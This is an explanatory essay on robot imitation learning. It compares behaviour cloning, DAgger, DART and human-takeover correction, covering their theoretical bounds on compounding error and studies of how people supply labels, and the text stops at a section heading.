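# Human takeover in robot imitation learning, compared with DAgger and DART

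## Why copied robot behaviour drifts, and what it costs to correct it

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. Somebody performs the task, a computer records what they did in each situation, and a learning algorithm fits a function that reproduces those choices. Showing a robot how to pick up a cup is usually much easier than writing rules or a numerical reward for it. But a robot that copies people imperfectly soon gets into situations its teachers never encountered, for which it has no examples to copy.

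Several methods try to supply the missing examples. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an expert marks what the robot should have done in the situations it reached. In DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), a computer disturbs the controls while a person demonstrates, so that the person has to recover. In takeover methods, a person watches the robot and takes control when it goes wrong. All of these methods take people's time, but for different tasks.

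### A car among parked cars

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) taught a car to drive down a two-lane, one-way road, weaving between parked cars without hitting one or leaving the road. The parked cars were roughly thirty metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. At each moment the car received a short list of numbers: its position across the road, its heading and speed, the distance to each edge of its lane, and the distance to the next parked car in each lane. It had to turn these into a steering angle and a speed.

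The policy is the function that turns such observations into an action, and is now nearly always a neural network. A rollout is one run of the policy, on the road or in a simulator. Training the policy requires an expert, which is whatever supplies the correct action. Kelly and colleagues used human drivers, but many simulation studies use a program. This matters for any comparison of effort, because a program doesn't get bored or overcorrect when the steering feels sluggish. An operator is a person who demonstrates, labels, watches or takes over. A label is the expert's action for one state (the situation of the car and its surroundings) at one time step.

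The simplest way to use labels is behaviour cloning, which fits the policy to the recorded actions by ordinary supervised learning, as one would train a program to recognise handwriting. The policy does not have to drive during this training. Kelly and colleagues started this way, with 10,000 labels.

That omission causes the drift. Supervised learning assumes that the inputs a function receives in use will resemble those it was trained on. But a steering command changes where the car is a moment later, so the policy's outputs affect its later inputs. If the policy turns a little late around a parked car, the car may end up half a metre nearer the edge of the road than the human driver ever was. The demonstrations don't show how to recover from there, because a competent driver never needed to. The policy's next command is therefore close to a guess, and a bad guess moves the car even nearer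 the edge.

Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches when it runs. Compounding error is the growth of small mistakes as each one moves the robot further from familiar states. Neither problem is new. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Pomerleau's self-driving car of the late 1980s, trained on human steering, would head for the edge of the road and fail to recover. The paper also splits a cloned policy's error into its average disagreement with the expert on the expert's own states and the additional disagreement when the policy is in control. Better fitting reduces the first part, but the second, which is due to covariate shift, can stay large even when the training error is very low.

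### How bad the drift can get

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out the worst case. Let a task last T steps, with each step costing between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the rate at which the cloned policy disagrees with the expert on states the expert visits, and let J be the expected total cost of a run. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

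One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. If mistakes did no lasting damage, the extra cost would be only about Tε.

If T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the policy agrees with the expert 99% of the time, and the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total cost over 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. An error rate of one in a thousand lowers the bound to 10, and one in ten thousand lowers it to 1.

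A policy may still succeed when the guarantee is empty, but 99% agreement alone is no evidence that it will. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give formulas for two examples that show the range of outcomes. In the first, a chain of predictions where each takes the previous one as its input, the formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 with the same T and ε. In the second, an imitation problem, the cloned policy's cost is (1 − εT) × J(expert) + T²ε, which gives the full 100 with the same numbers. That formula fits a policy that makes all its errors on the first step and cannot recover, because an average error of 1% over a hundred steps can mean one certain error at the start.

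Later theoretical work has both weakened and strengthened this result. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the extra cost of behaviour cloning can grow linearly with T rather than quadratically. This holds when training uses the logarithmic loss (which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability), the expert is deterministic, and the candidate policies include one identical to the expert and use the same rule at every time step.

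Steering is continuous, so a learned policy will hardly ever match a human's steering angle exactly. If ε counts every mismatch as an error, it is close to 1 and the 2010 bound is too loose to be useful. It is more useful to measure how far off the angle is. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is worse than quadratic growth, even in systems where disturbances die away on their own, provided the learned policy is smooth and reasonably simple.

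Two methods can prevent exponential error growth without anyone correcting the robot. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that a policy can avoid this growth by predicting an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and carrying it out before observing again. This works if the robot's dynamics are stable without feedback. If they may not be, adding noise during the demonstrations also works, as long as the expert's own control is stable.

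It is less clear how much compounding error matters in practice. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained policies to screw a leg onto a simulated table, with scripted programs as experts. They judged the importance of compounding error indirectly, by finding how many actions a policy should execute between observations to perform best. Compounding error mattered a good deal with 100 demonstrations, but its influence was modest with 200 to 1,000. Three rounds of takeover-style corrections mostly fixed fumbles such as missed insertions, but they didn't fix a failure in which the robot repeatedly lined up the leg without ever inserting it. Zeng and colleagues trace that failure to pauses and repeated motions in the demonstrations, which a policy that sees only the last two camera frames cannot interpret. This evidence comes from one task,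 though they expect the result to carry over to others. It suggests that at least some failures that look like drift have another cause, and that more corrections of the same kind may not help.

### Where the corrections come from

*PredActor* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, distinguishes who visits a state, who supplies its label, and whether the sample goes into the training data. This distinction makes *HG-DAgger*, DAgger and DART easier to tell apart.

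In DAgger, the policy drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches. The policy then trains again on these labels and all the earlier ones. In the simplest version, the expert drives only in the first round. After that, a person labelling live turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car, even if it is heading for a parked car. A variant executes the expert's action at some randomly chosen steps. DAgger improves the guarantee from quadratic to linear growth in T when the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes with little further loss in performance.

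With DART, the operator, rather than the policy, drives the whole time. A computer adds random disturbances to the operator's commands, so the car swerves slightly, the operator steers it back, and the recovery is recorded as training data. Laskey and colleagues set the size and direction of the noise to resemble the trained policy's errors, so that the operator demonstrates how to recover from roughly the mistakes the robot would make.

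In takeover methods, the policy controls the robot while a human operator watches. When the robot gets into trouble, the operator takes control, brings it back to safety and returns control to the policy. In the driving version by Kelly and colleagues, the operator turns the wheel to take control and presses a button to give it back, and only the stretches under human control enter the training data. Each such stretch is called a takeover, and the states and actions recorded during it are called a corrective demonstration. These methods are human-gated because the operator decides when to take and return control, whereas in robot-gated methods an algorithm determines when to ask for help.

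### The claim about takeovers

Takeovers seem to make the best use of the operator's effort, since the operator acts only when something is going wrong and has real control while doing so. *ReIL* (Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita, 2022) claims in its opening sentence that takeover-based imitation offers users "a more convenient and sample efficient data collection process" than DAgger and DART. A sample-efficient method reaches a given performance with less data.

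Parnichkun and colleagues didn't test this in their experiments, which included neither DAgger nor DART. They compared ReIL, which adds reinforcement learning to takeovers, with reduced versions of itself and with two other takeover methods, HG-DAgger and IARL. They used a simulated pole-balancing task with a program as the expert, and a small wheeled robot with a person as the expert. The closest they came to running DAgger or DART was having the robot's operator give DAgger-style labels while the policy drove, but they used those labels to measure the policy's error, not to train it.

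Older experiments fill part of the gap. Kelly and colleagues compared takeovers with DAgger, using human drivers and equal numbers of labels, but left out DART. Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger only in simulation, where a program acted as the expert. Their test with four human operators compared DART with plain behaviour cloning instead. As for "convenient", Parnichkun and colleagues call DAgger's and DART's data collection unintuitive, but they didn't ask any users. The sentence is best read as a fairly plausible hypothesis.

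### What to count

Testing it means deciding what counts as a sample, and what else the operator pays. At least six units are available.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | One expert action for one state | How hard the action was to judge |
| Whole demonstration | One performance of the task from start to finish | Its length, and any partial correction |
| Supervised step | One time step with the operator in control | Watching, and labelling while the policy drives |
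| Operator minute | A minute of a person's time | Strain; often watching and resetting too, depending on the study |
| Context switch | One change of control between robot and operator | How long the operator then stays in control |
| Robot time | Time for which the collection occupies the robot | Whether anybody has to be there |

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines some of these demands on the operator into a single measure of burden, B = L × C + D, where C is the expected number of context switches in a run, D the number of supervised steps, and L the time one switch takes, measured in steps. If the operator has to put down other work and walk over to the robot, L is large, and many short takeovers burden the operator more than a few long ones with the same number of supervised steps. The paper notes that human-gated methods assume somebody is watching continuously,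 but its formula has no term for that watching.

The unit used to measure human effort can determine how the methods compare. Parnichkun and colleagues count supervised steps. In DAgger's simplest form, the operator never controls the robot after the first round, so this count leaves out its corrections, even though someone had to label every state. In DART, every step is supervised.

Current papers still differ in how they measure the effort of correction. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each method that collected extra data about the same amount of active human control, 113 seconds on one pushing task and 128 on another. This count leaves out offline annotation and time spent attending the robot, so it excludes the watching that one of the compared methods requires of an operator, who must decide when to step in. *SteerUMI* (2026), which collects corrections on a hand-held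 device without a robot, reports its comparison with HG-DAgger both per round of 100 episodes and per unit of collection time, so readers can see whether the result depends on the measure.

In theory, whether interactive methods can beat behaviour cloning depends on what is counted. Foster and colleagues showed that if one counts whole demonstrations, no interactive method can beat behaviour cloning in general. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted individual labels instead and proved that a version of DAgger which asks for one label per round has the better guarantee. Their result requires that the expert can recover easily from mistakes and that a label given on request doesn't cost too much more than one from an ordinary demonstration. In simulated walking and running tasks, with programs as experts, their method matched or beat behaviour cloning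 on several tasks with half as many labels. The proof doesn't cover takeovers. Li and Zhang remark in a footnote that a short corrective demonstration may well be cheaper than labelling each of its states separately, but they leave the cost analysis to future work.

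## DAgger: labelling the states the robot reaches

DAgger's procedure is short, and its guarantee is better than the classical guarantee for behaviour cloning. But the procedure is awkward to use with people because they have to judge the right action without controlling the robot.

### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues set out the procedure in 2011:

1. The expert performs the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
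2. The robot runs for T steps under a mixture of expert and policy. At each step of round i it executes the expert's action with probability β_i, and otherwise the policy's.
3. The expert labels every state in that run, including those where the robot followed the policy.
4. The computer adds the new labels to all the earlier ones.
5. The computer trains a new policy on the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

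After N rounds one keeps the policy that does best on validation data, which may not be the last one.

Step 4 keeps the old labels because a car trained only on its latest run might learn to steer away from the edge of the road but forget how to drive in the middle.

The mixture in step 2 is optional. β is usually 1 in the first round, which makes that round an ordinary demonstration. After that, β can drop straight to zero or shrink gradually, say by half each round. Shrinking it gradually can help because the early policies are bad and may spend their runs in states that no later policy will reach. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds goes to zero.

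The 2011 experiments included both kinds of expert. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering labels for a kart on a track floating in space. The policy was a linear function of a tiny image of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the human laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and after 15 rounds it never did.

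In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the program always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations didn't show what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's runs reached those positions, and the policy learned to get out of them. A little mixing helped slightly here. Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage when β was halved each round, against 2,980 when it dropped straight to zero, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Ross and colleagues suggest that without mixing, the early rounds collected too many near-identical records of Mario stuck in one place.

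### Why the guarantee is linear in T

The proof treats the rounds as turns in an online prediction problem. In each round the algorithm chooses a policy, then observes its loss, which is the average disagreement with the expert on the states the policy has just visited. Regret is the average of these losses minus the average loss of the single policy that does best on the states from all the rounds. An algorithm is "no-regret" if this difference shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex, roughly meaning that its graph is a bowl with no flat stretches.

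Let ε_N be the average loss of that best single policy. As the regret vanishes, the average loss over the rounds falls to ε_N or less, and at least one of the policies does as well as the average. Once the expert stops sharing control, each policy's loss is measured on states it reached itself, so the loss already includes the effect of covariate shift.

It remains to turn disagreement into cost. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the expected cost of the rest of a run, if the expert acts from then on. Now imagine a run in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert for the remainder. Giving the policy one more step adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step. Going from no steps to all T of them, the additions come to at most uTε_N. Hence

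J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with T.

With T = 100 and an error rate of 0.01, the behaviour cloning bound on the extra cost was 100. If the expert can undo any mistake in one step (u = 1), DAgger's bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, plus the constant. If undoing a mistake takes up to five steps, it is 5. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, as when a car goes off a cliff, the expert couldn't have recovered either, so labels cannot help much, and with u = 100 the bound is again 100.

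The 0.01 error rate is defined differently for the two methods, though. For behaviour cloning, it is the error on the expert's own states. For DAgger, it is the lowest achievable average error on all the states the successive policies reached, including odd positions that call for unusual manoeuvres. A policy that has 1% error on the expert's states may do much worse on the states DAgger collects.

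The theorem's guarantee also requires many rounds. With unlimited runs in each round, it requires roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a fixed number of runs per round, it requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is 10,000 for u = 1 and T = 100, ignoring constants. The kart needed 15 rounds, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much labelling a real task takes.

*On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) notes that DAgger's data requirement grows about linearly with T when the loss is strongly convex, but quadratically when it is merely convex. The loss for the kart's linear policy was strongly convex. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so for most current robot policies the theorem explains why DAgger might work but doesn't guarantee that it will. The survey *Physical AI* (2026)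 similarly says that the bounds depend on the error achievable in the states the policy visits, and don't guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

### Getting labels from people

A program can label any state instantly, whether or not the robot carries out its answer. There are three ways to get labels from people, and each has a drawback.

The operator can label states live by working controls that have no effect on the robot. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, did this with a small drone flying through woods. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed, and the policy chose how fast to move left or right. After the first round, the pilot kept moving the joystick while the policy flew. Choosing left or right was easy, but without seeing the drone respond, the pilot found it hard to judge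 how far to push the stick and tended to turn too much. Performance can degrade quickly if the policy imitates these exaggerated turns. To help the pilot, the team drew a line on the camera image showing roughly where the command would have sent the drone.

The correct label also came late if the drone suddenly veered towards a tree, because a pilot who is only labelling has to react to the drone, whereas a pilot in control knows what it is about to do. The problem grew worse with speed.

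Alternatively, the operator can share control at random, as in the mixture with β. The operator's actions then affect the robot, but only intermittently. At five decisions a second with β = 0.5, control would switch two or three times a second on average, and probably no one could steer normally like that. The kart experiment avoided the problem by setting β to zero after the first lap.

The third option is to label a recording afterwards. To deal with the delay, Ross and colleagues replayed the drone's video at one-third speed while the pilot entered the commands. This gives the pilot time to think, but the pilot can't share control because the flight is already over.

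The drone can still crash into a tree. Pure DAgger needs labels for the states the policy reaches, including those just before a crash. The team therefore let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing, and accepted that the data would cover only the safer part of the policy's behaviour. They argue that the guarantee still holds if the algorithm can learn a policy that stays within that safe region. This early use of DAgger on a physical robot already relied on takeovers, though for safety rather than as the source of the labels.

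After three rounds of training, the pilot no longer had to intervene when the drone flew indoors among fake trees. In a dense wood, after three rounds and 1.2 km of training flight, the drone averaged about 40 metres between failures, compared with about 80 for the human pilot. In a sparser park it averaged about 50 metres. There, 29.3% of its failures came from trees outside the camera's narrow view, and another 31.7% involved branches and leaves that were hard to see. More labels would have done little to prevent the failures caused by trees outside the view. The experiments also compared each round's policy with the previous one, not with a policy cloned from an equal amount of ordinary demonstration, so some of the improvement may reflect extra data.

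One current use of DAgger avoids the difficulties of human labelling by using programs as experts. In *Data-Efficient Multitask DAgger*, Fu, Gong and colleagues (2025) first trained a separate expert for each simulated task by reinforcement learning, giving it the exact positions of objects. These experts then labelled the states reached by a single policy that sees only camera images or 3D point clouds. The method shifts control gradually from the experts to the policy, as in the 2011 mixture, and collects more data on tasks where the policy is failing or improving fastest. The policy also worked on a real robot without any real training data. Although their experts are programs, Fu and colleagues describe the burden of querying the expert at every time step as a key limitation of DAgger.

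### Ten people and a pile of blocks

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck et al., 2016) is the most direct test of whether people can do DAgger's labelling. Ten Berkeley students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. The arm could only rotate at its base and extend or retract. The policy was a deep neural network that took its observations from an overhead camera. A run succeeded if at least one object ended up with its centre 10 cm or more from all the others.

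The students knew some robotics but not the algorithms under test. After practising both methods, each gave 20 demonstrations by driving the arm with an Xbox controller. Each then gave 40 more demonstrations the same way and, separately, labelled 40 runs of the learned policy in two rounds of 20. The order of these two tasks varied between students. To label a run, they watched a half-speed video of it and used a mouse to indicate what the arm should have done. An overlay showed the size of the command. The session took about two hours per person.

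Each method therefore had 60 trajectories per student. The policies trained with DAgger succeeded about 40% of the time, and those trained on demonstrations alone about 60%, over 30 test arrangements each. Laskey and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant.

They looked for two causes, one of which was that people might label badly. Five of the students each drove the arm through five demonstrations, then tried to reproduce their own commands with the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending and retracting, whereas consistent labelling would have given a correlation close to 1. The students had chosen to visit these states themselves, so the inconsistency can't be due to the robot reaching strange states. It could be due to the missing feedback or to the switch from a game controller to a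 mouse, and the test doesn't separate the two.

The other suspected cause was that the corrections are harder to learn. The demonstrations stayed near the paths needed for the task, while DAgger's runs strayed across the table into places where the arm would have to back up or change direction sharply. On held-out data, the DAgger policies had larger errors, 3.4 mm against 2.1 mm in translation and 0.014 against 0.009 radians in rotation. The paper also calls these differences significant, but they are only about 1.3 and 1.6 standard errors, based on the standard errors it reports and treating the two groups as independent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for inconsistent labels.

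The study was a pilot with one task, one interface and only two rounds of DAgger, but it shows that a label from a person watching a video can be much less useful than one from the same person controlling the robot.

### Does a bigger model remove the need?

The same paper tested whether DAgger's advantage depends on using a weak model. In a simulated 15 × 15 grid, a robot had to reach a goal square and stay there while avoiding penalty squares. Each move had a 0.16 probability of going somewhere other than intended. The expert was a program that computed the best action for every square. The test covered 100 random grids.

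DAgger did better than behaviour cloning when the policy was a linear classifier, though neither matched the expert. When the policy was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, which could represent the expert's policy, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. Random errors in the labels slowed both methods about equally.

I would expect this result to depend heavily on the grid.

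The grid has only 225 squares, and the random slips also pushed the expert off course, so its demonstrations already contained recoveries. A camera-guided arm has far more possible states, and a careful operator rarely goes off course. Label errors on the grid were also equally common under both methods, whereas the human study suggests that retroactive labels are worse.

Laskey and colleagues also built a case where DAgger never matches behaviour cloning. A simulated point mass had to reach a target on a plane, and it became four times heavier in one distant region. The expert, again a program, used a different linear rule in each region, but the policy could learn only one. The demonstrations never entered the heavy region, so behaviour cloning learned the right rule. DAgger's runs did enter it, so its policy had to compromise between the two rules, even though it needed only the first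 to reach the target.

### How DAgger can settle on the worse policy

An example from the same paper shows that even unlimited labels may not help. A robot descends a tree in three moves, going left or right each time. Its policy must be either "always left" or "always right". The expert goes left at the top, then left in the left half of the tree and right in the right half. At the top, an attempt to go left slips to the right with probability 1/4, while an attempt to go right always works.

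"Always left" is the better rule. It disagrees with the expert twice after a slip and never otherwise, for an average of 0.5 disagreements per run. "Always right" disagrees once in every run, at the top.

Behaviour cloning finds the better rule because training in effect picks the more common label. Three quarters of the demonstrations are left-left-left and one quarter are left-right-right, so with enough demonstrations the "left" labels outnumber the "right" ones.

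If more than three quarters of DAgger's initial demonstrations happen to contain a slip, "right" wins the first vote. The robot then goes right on every run, and the expert labels each run left-right-right. That adds two votes for "right" and one for "left", so the majority never changes. The chance of this is 1 in 4 with a single initial demonstration and about 1 in 2,400 with ten.

This is consistent with the 2011 theorem, which compares DAgger with the best single policy on the states DAgger visited. In the right half of the tree, that policy always goes right, which is the wrong choice on one step in three. So ε_N is about 1/3, which is so large that the guarantee is of little use.

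The example depends on the policy being too limited to go left at the top and right further down. A network that could tell these positions apart would match the expert everywhere, so the example is a weak argument against using DAgger with large networks. A large network could still have the same limitation if its cameras couldn't distinguish two situations that call for different actions.

### Counting demonstrations or counting labels

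The theoretical case for DAgger came under pressure in 2024, when Foster and colleagues improved the guarantee for behaviour cloning. Their analysis uses rewards instead of costs. Let R be the largest total reward a run can earn, B the number of candidate policies, and n the number of demonstrations. The shortfall is how much less the policy earns than the expert, on average. Leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, their bounds are

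- behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss: shortfall ≤ R × ln B / n
- DAgger, with every state labelled in n runs: shortfall ≤ μ × T × ln B / n

Here μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. It corresponds to u in the 2011 bound. If the reward per step is at most 1, then R is at most T, so DAgger's bound is better only when μ is below 1.

The improvement comes from looking at whole runs. With a deterministic expert, a run under the policy and a run under the expert are the same until the first disagreement. The chance of any disagreement during a run is therefore the same whether the policy or the expert is in control, so moving from the expert's states to the policy's states does not multiply the error. A run loses at most R if there is a disagreement and nothing otherwise.

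To prove that no method does better in general, Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Although μ is only 1 in this problem, any method can fall short by at least a constant times T/n, even if it may query the expert in every state it visits.

The paper describes limits to this result. DAgger can do better than behaviour cloning if the policy has separate parameters for each time step. Interaction can also help when the expert's behaviour is complicated but its corrections are simple. In one constructed example, the expert's first move is elaborate and hard to copy, but its second move easily repairs any mistake. DAgger learns the repair from a handful of runs, while behaviour cloning has to learn the elaborate move. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but they expect interaction to have practical benefits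 that depend on the problem.

Li and Zhang accept this analysis and change the unit. Labelling a whole run means labelling T closely related states before the policy gets any chance to improve. Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks for one label and updates immediately. With N labels its bound is

shortfall ≤ μ × T × ln B / N

The formula looks like DAgger's, but N counts single labels where n counted whole runs, each containing T of them.

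A requested label may take more effort than a label from an ordinary demonstration, because somebody has to judge an unfamiliar situation. Suppose it takes C times as much, with C at least 1. The effort spent on N requested labels could then produce CN/T demonstrations instead, giving behaviour cloning a bound of R × T × ln B / (C × N). Stagger therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ.

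Suppose T = 100, R = 100, μ = 5 and ln B = 10, and the budget is enough for 10,000 demonstration labels. This is enough for 100 demonstrations, which give a behaviour cloning bound of 10.

| C | Labels the budget buys | Stagger's bound | Behaviour cloning's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 250 | 20 | 10 |

The break-even point is R/μ = 20. It depends on the largest share of a run's reward that a single mistake can lose. If one mistake could lose half the total reward, μ would be 50 and the break-even point would be 2. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one mistake can turn certain success into certain failure, R/μ is 1 and Stagger never has an advantage.

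None of these studies measured C for people. C also covers only the effort of obtaining a label, not the label's accuracy, and the students' correlation of 0.22 suggests that accuracy may be the bigger problem. The comparison leaves out takeovers, and Li and Zhang do not count robot time. In the second row of the table, Stagger needs 5,000 separate runs, each followed by an update, whereas behaviour cloning needs 100 demonstrations. That is fine in a simulator but would take a lot of time on a real arm.

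### Starting from demonstrations

The analysis of Stagger assumes that it starts with no demonstrations. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, Warm-Stagger, first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with a set of demonstrations, then collects expert labels one state at a time, as Stagger does. Its guarantee is nearly as good as the better of the guarantees for using only demonstrations or only single labels.

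Warm-Stagger can also do much better than either behaviour cloning or Stagger without demonstrations. The paper's example resembles driving along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong action is fatal. Now and then the car drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area that it must know how to leave. The expert never visits the rest area, so a cloned policy gets stuck there. Stagger without demonstrations keeps going over the cliff before it has learned much about the edge. Warm-Stagger learns to handle the edge from the demonstrations and then needs only about one label for the rest area. In a simulation of this problem, Warm-Stagger clearly outperformed both alternatives with 800 demonstration labels, but with 200 it still had to learn much about the edge by falling off.

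Warm-Stagger had the best results overall on four simulated walking and running tasks when the budget was split suitably between demonstration labels and requested labels. The experts were programs, and each requested label counted as two demonstration labels against the budget. This method is close to how people already use DAgger, since the 2011 procedure also starts with demonstrations. The example gives a reason to collect enough demonstrations where early mistakes are fatal.

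### Experts who make mistakes, and continuous actions

Both of these analyses assume an expert who never makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead considers an expert who takes a wrong action with some fixed probability, and aims to match what that expert would achieve without errors. Once the error rate exceeds roughly 1/T, learning from demonstrations alone needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with T. One reason is that clean demonstrations become rare: at an error rate of 5%, fewer than 1% of 100-step runs contain no mistake. Querying the same expert on the states the learner reaches needs only polynomially many rounds.

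This result may be less favourable to DAgger with people than it looks. The model gives the expert the same error rate in both settings, but the 2016 study suggests that people make more errors when they label than when they drive. The experiments of Sriraman and colleagues don't test this, because they used language models doing arithmetic, with another model as the expert.

Some analyses are also hard to apply to robots because robot commands are usually continuous. Zhang and colleagues point out that analyses like Foster's measure the difference between policies in a way that doesn't work for deterministic policies with continuous actions, since two such policies almost never choose exactly the same action. Li and Zhang's proofs also assume discrete actions, although their walking and running experiments used continuous ones.

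For continuous control, the stability of the system may matter more than who supplies the labels. Tu and colleagues studied systems in which two runs under the expert's control converge over time. When they converge quickly, and the learned policy is required to have the same property, the number of runs needed doesn't grow with T for behaviour cloning or for a DAgger-like algorithm. When they converge more slowly, the number grows for both, and faster for the DAgger-like algorithm. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the DAgger-like algorithm needs more data.

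Simchowitz and colleagues found that behaviour cloning can also avoid compounding error, even with continuous actions, if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the states the expert normally visits. The learned policy doesn't need to control the robot while such data are collected.

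## DART: adding noise while a person demonstrates

In DART, the operator drives throughout while a computer adds noise to the commands. The computer records the operator's original command as the label. Suppose a driver steers straight ahead and the noise turns the wheels a little to the left. The recording pairs the car's position with "straight ahead". When the driver sees the drift and steers right, the recording pairs the new position with that correction. If the computer recorded the noisy commands instead, the policy would learn to swerve. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a simulated running robot, and the resulting policies failed badly.

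### Choosing the noise

Nobody knows what mistakes the trained policy will make until after training, so the noise can't match them from the start. Laskey and colleagues therefore work in rounds:

1. The operator gives some demonstrations, with no noise or with an initial guess at it.
2. The computer trains a policy on all the demonstrations so far.
3. It compares the policy's action with the operator's at each recorded state, and estimates the covariance of the errors.
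4. It scales this covariance to match the total error expected of the final policy.
5. The operator gives more demonstrations with noise of that covariance, and the loop returns to step 2.

For step 3, let e be the policy's action minus the operator's at one time step, written as a column of numbers with one entry per control. The estimate is

Σ̂ = average of e eᵀ over all the steps

Each diagonal entry of Σ̂ is the mean squared error in one control. The other entries show whether errors in two controls tend to occur together. In simulation, the team estimated Σ̂ from demonstrations held out from training, because a policy's errors are usually smaller on its training data than on new data. If the robot chooses from a short list of actions, such as left and right, the computer instead replaces the operator's action with a different one chosen at random, at the same rate as the policy disagreed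 with the operator.

Even held-out errors may understate how wrong the policy will be once it drifts, which is the reason for step 4. Let α be a guess at the final policy's total squared error over a run of T steps. The injected noise has covariance

Σ_α = α / (T × tr(Σ̂)) × Σ̂

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Suppose a robot has two controls and Σ̂ = diag(0.04, 0.01), so its typical errors are 0.2 in the first control and 0.1 in the second. The trace is 0.05. If the experimenters expect the final policy's squared error to be three times as large, they set α = 3T × 0.05 = 0.15T. The scaling factor is then 0.15T / 0.05T = 3, so the injected noise has covariance diag(0.12, 0.03), and typical disturbances are about 0.35 and 0.17. The first control still gets twice as much noise as the second, and each disturbance is √3, or about 1.7, times the typical error in that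 control.

### The bound behind the formula

The covariance formula comes from a bound on covariate shift. Let L_demo be the policy's expected total disagreement with the expert on the noisy demonstrations, and L_run the same quantity on the policy's own runs, with the disagreement at each step between 0 and 1. Then

|L_demo − L_run| ≤ T × √(KL / 2)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the distribution of noisy demonstrations predicts the policy's runs. It is zero if the two distributions match. Choosing the noise that minimises KL gives the estimate in step 3, provided that the current policy and the recorded demonstrations can substitute for the final policy and its runs.

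With plain behaviour cloning and a deterministic expert, KL is infinite as soon as the policy makes any error, because the expert would never have taken that action. Laskey and colleagues argue that Gaussian noise makes it finite. Even so, the bound is better read as a reason for the formula than as a guarantee. The left-hand side can't exceed T, so the bound is uninformative unless KL is below 2. And if the policy is deterministic, KL stays infinite even with the noise, because a continuous distribution gives any single action a probability of zero.

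The argument also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert acts. Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this might not always be true of people.

### Simulated walkers

The first experiments used four simulated bodies (Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid) that had to move forward without falling. The expert was a neural network trained to walk by reinforcement learning. DART matched DAgger on all four tasks, while behaviour cloning fell short on Walker and Humanoid.

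Humanoid was the hardest task, with 17 controls and a state described by 376 numbers. During data collection, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while DAgger's runs earned over 80% less than the expert. That difference matters for safety on a real robot, though a simulated fall does no damage.

DART also reached the target performance on Humanoid in about a third of DAgger's computing time. DAgger retrained its policy after every run, whereas DART started with 50 demonstrations and then retrained after every 25. When DAgger retrained as rarely as DART, it did much worse.

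It is less clear that the noise needs to match the shape of the policy's errors. Laskey and colleagues found that noise of equal size in every control did badly, and took this as a sign that the noise needs optimising, but they had fixed its variance at 1 whatever the policy's errors were. They also tested noise with a randomly drawn shape, varying its overall size. At a well-chosen size, the random shapes worked as well as DART, while much larger or smaller noise could make the policy's errors far worse. On these tasks, the size of the noise seems to matter more than its shape, and the size depends on the guess α. In the simulations, they avoided guessing by setting α to T × tr(Σ̂), which leaves the estimated covariance unscaled.

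### Four operators and a mustard bottle

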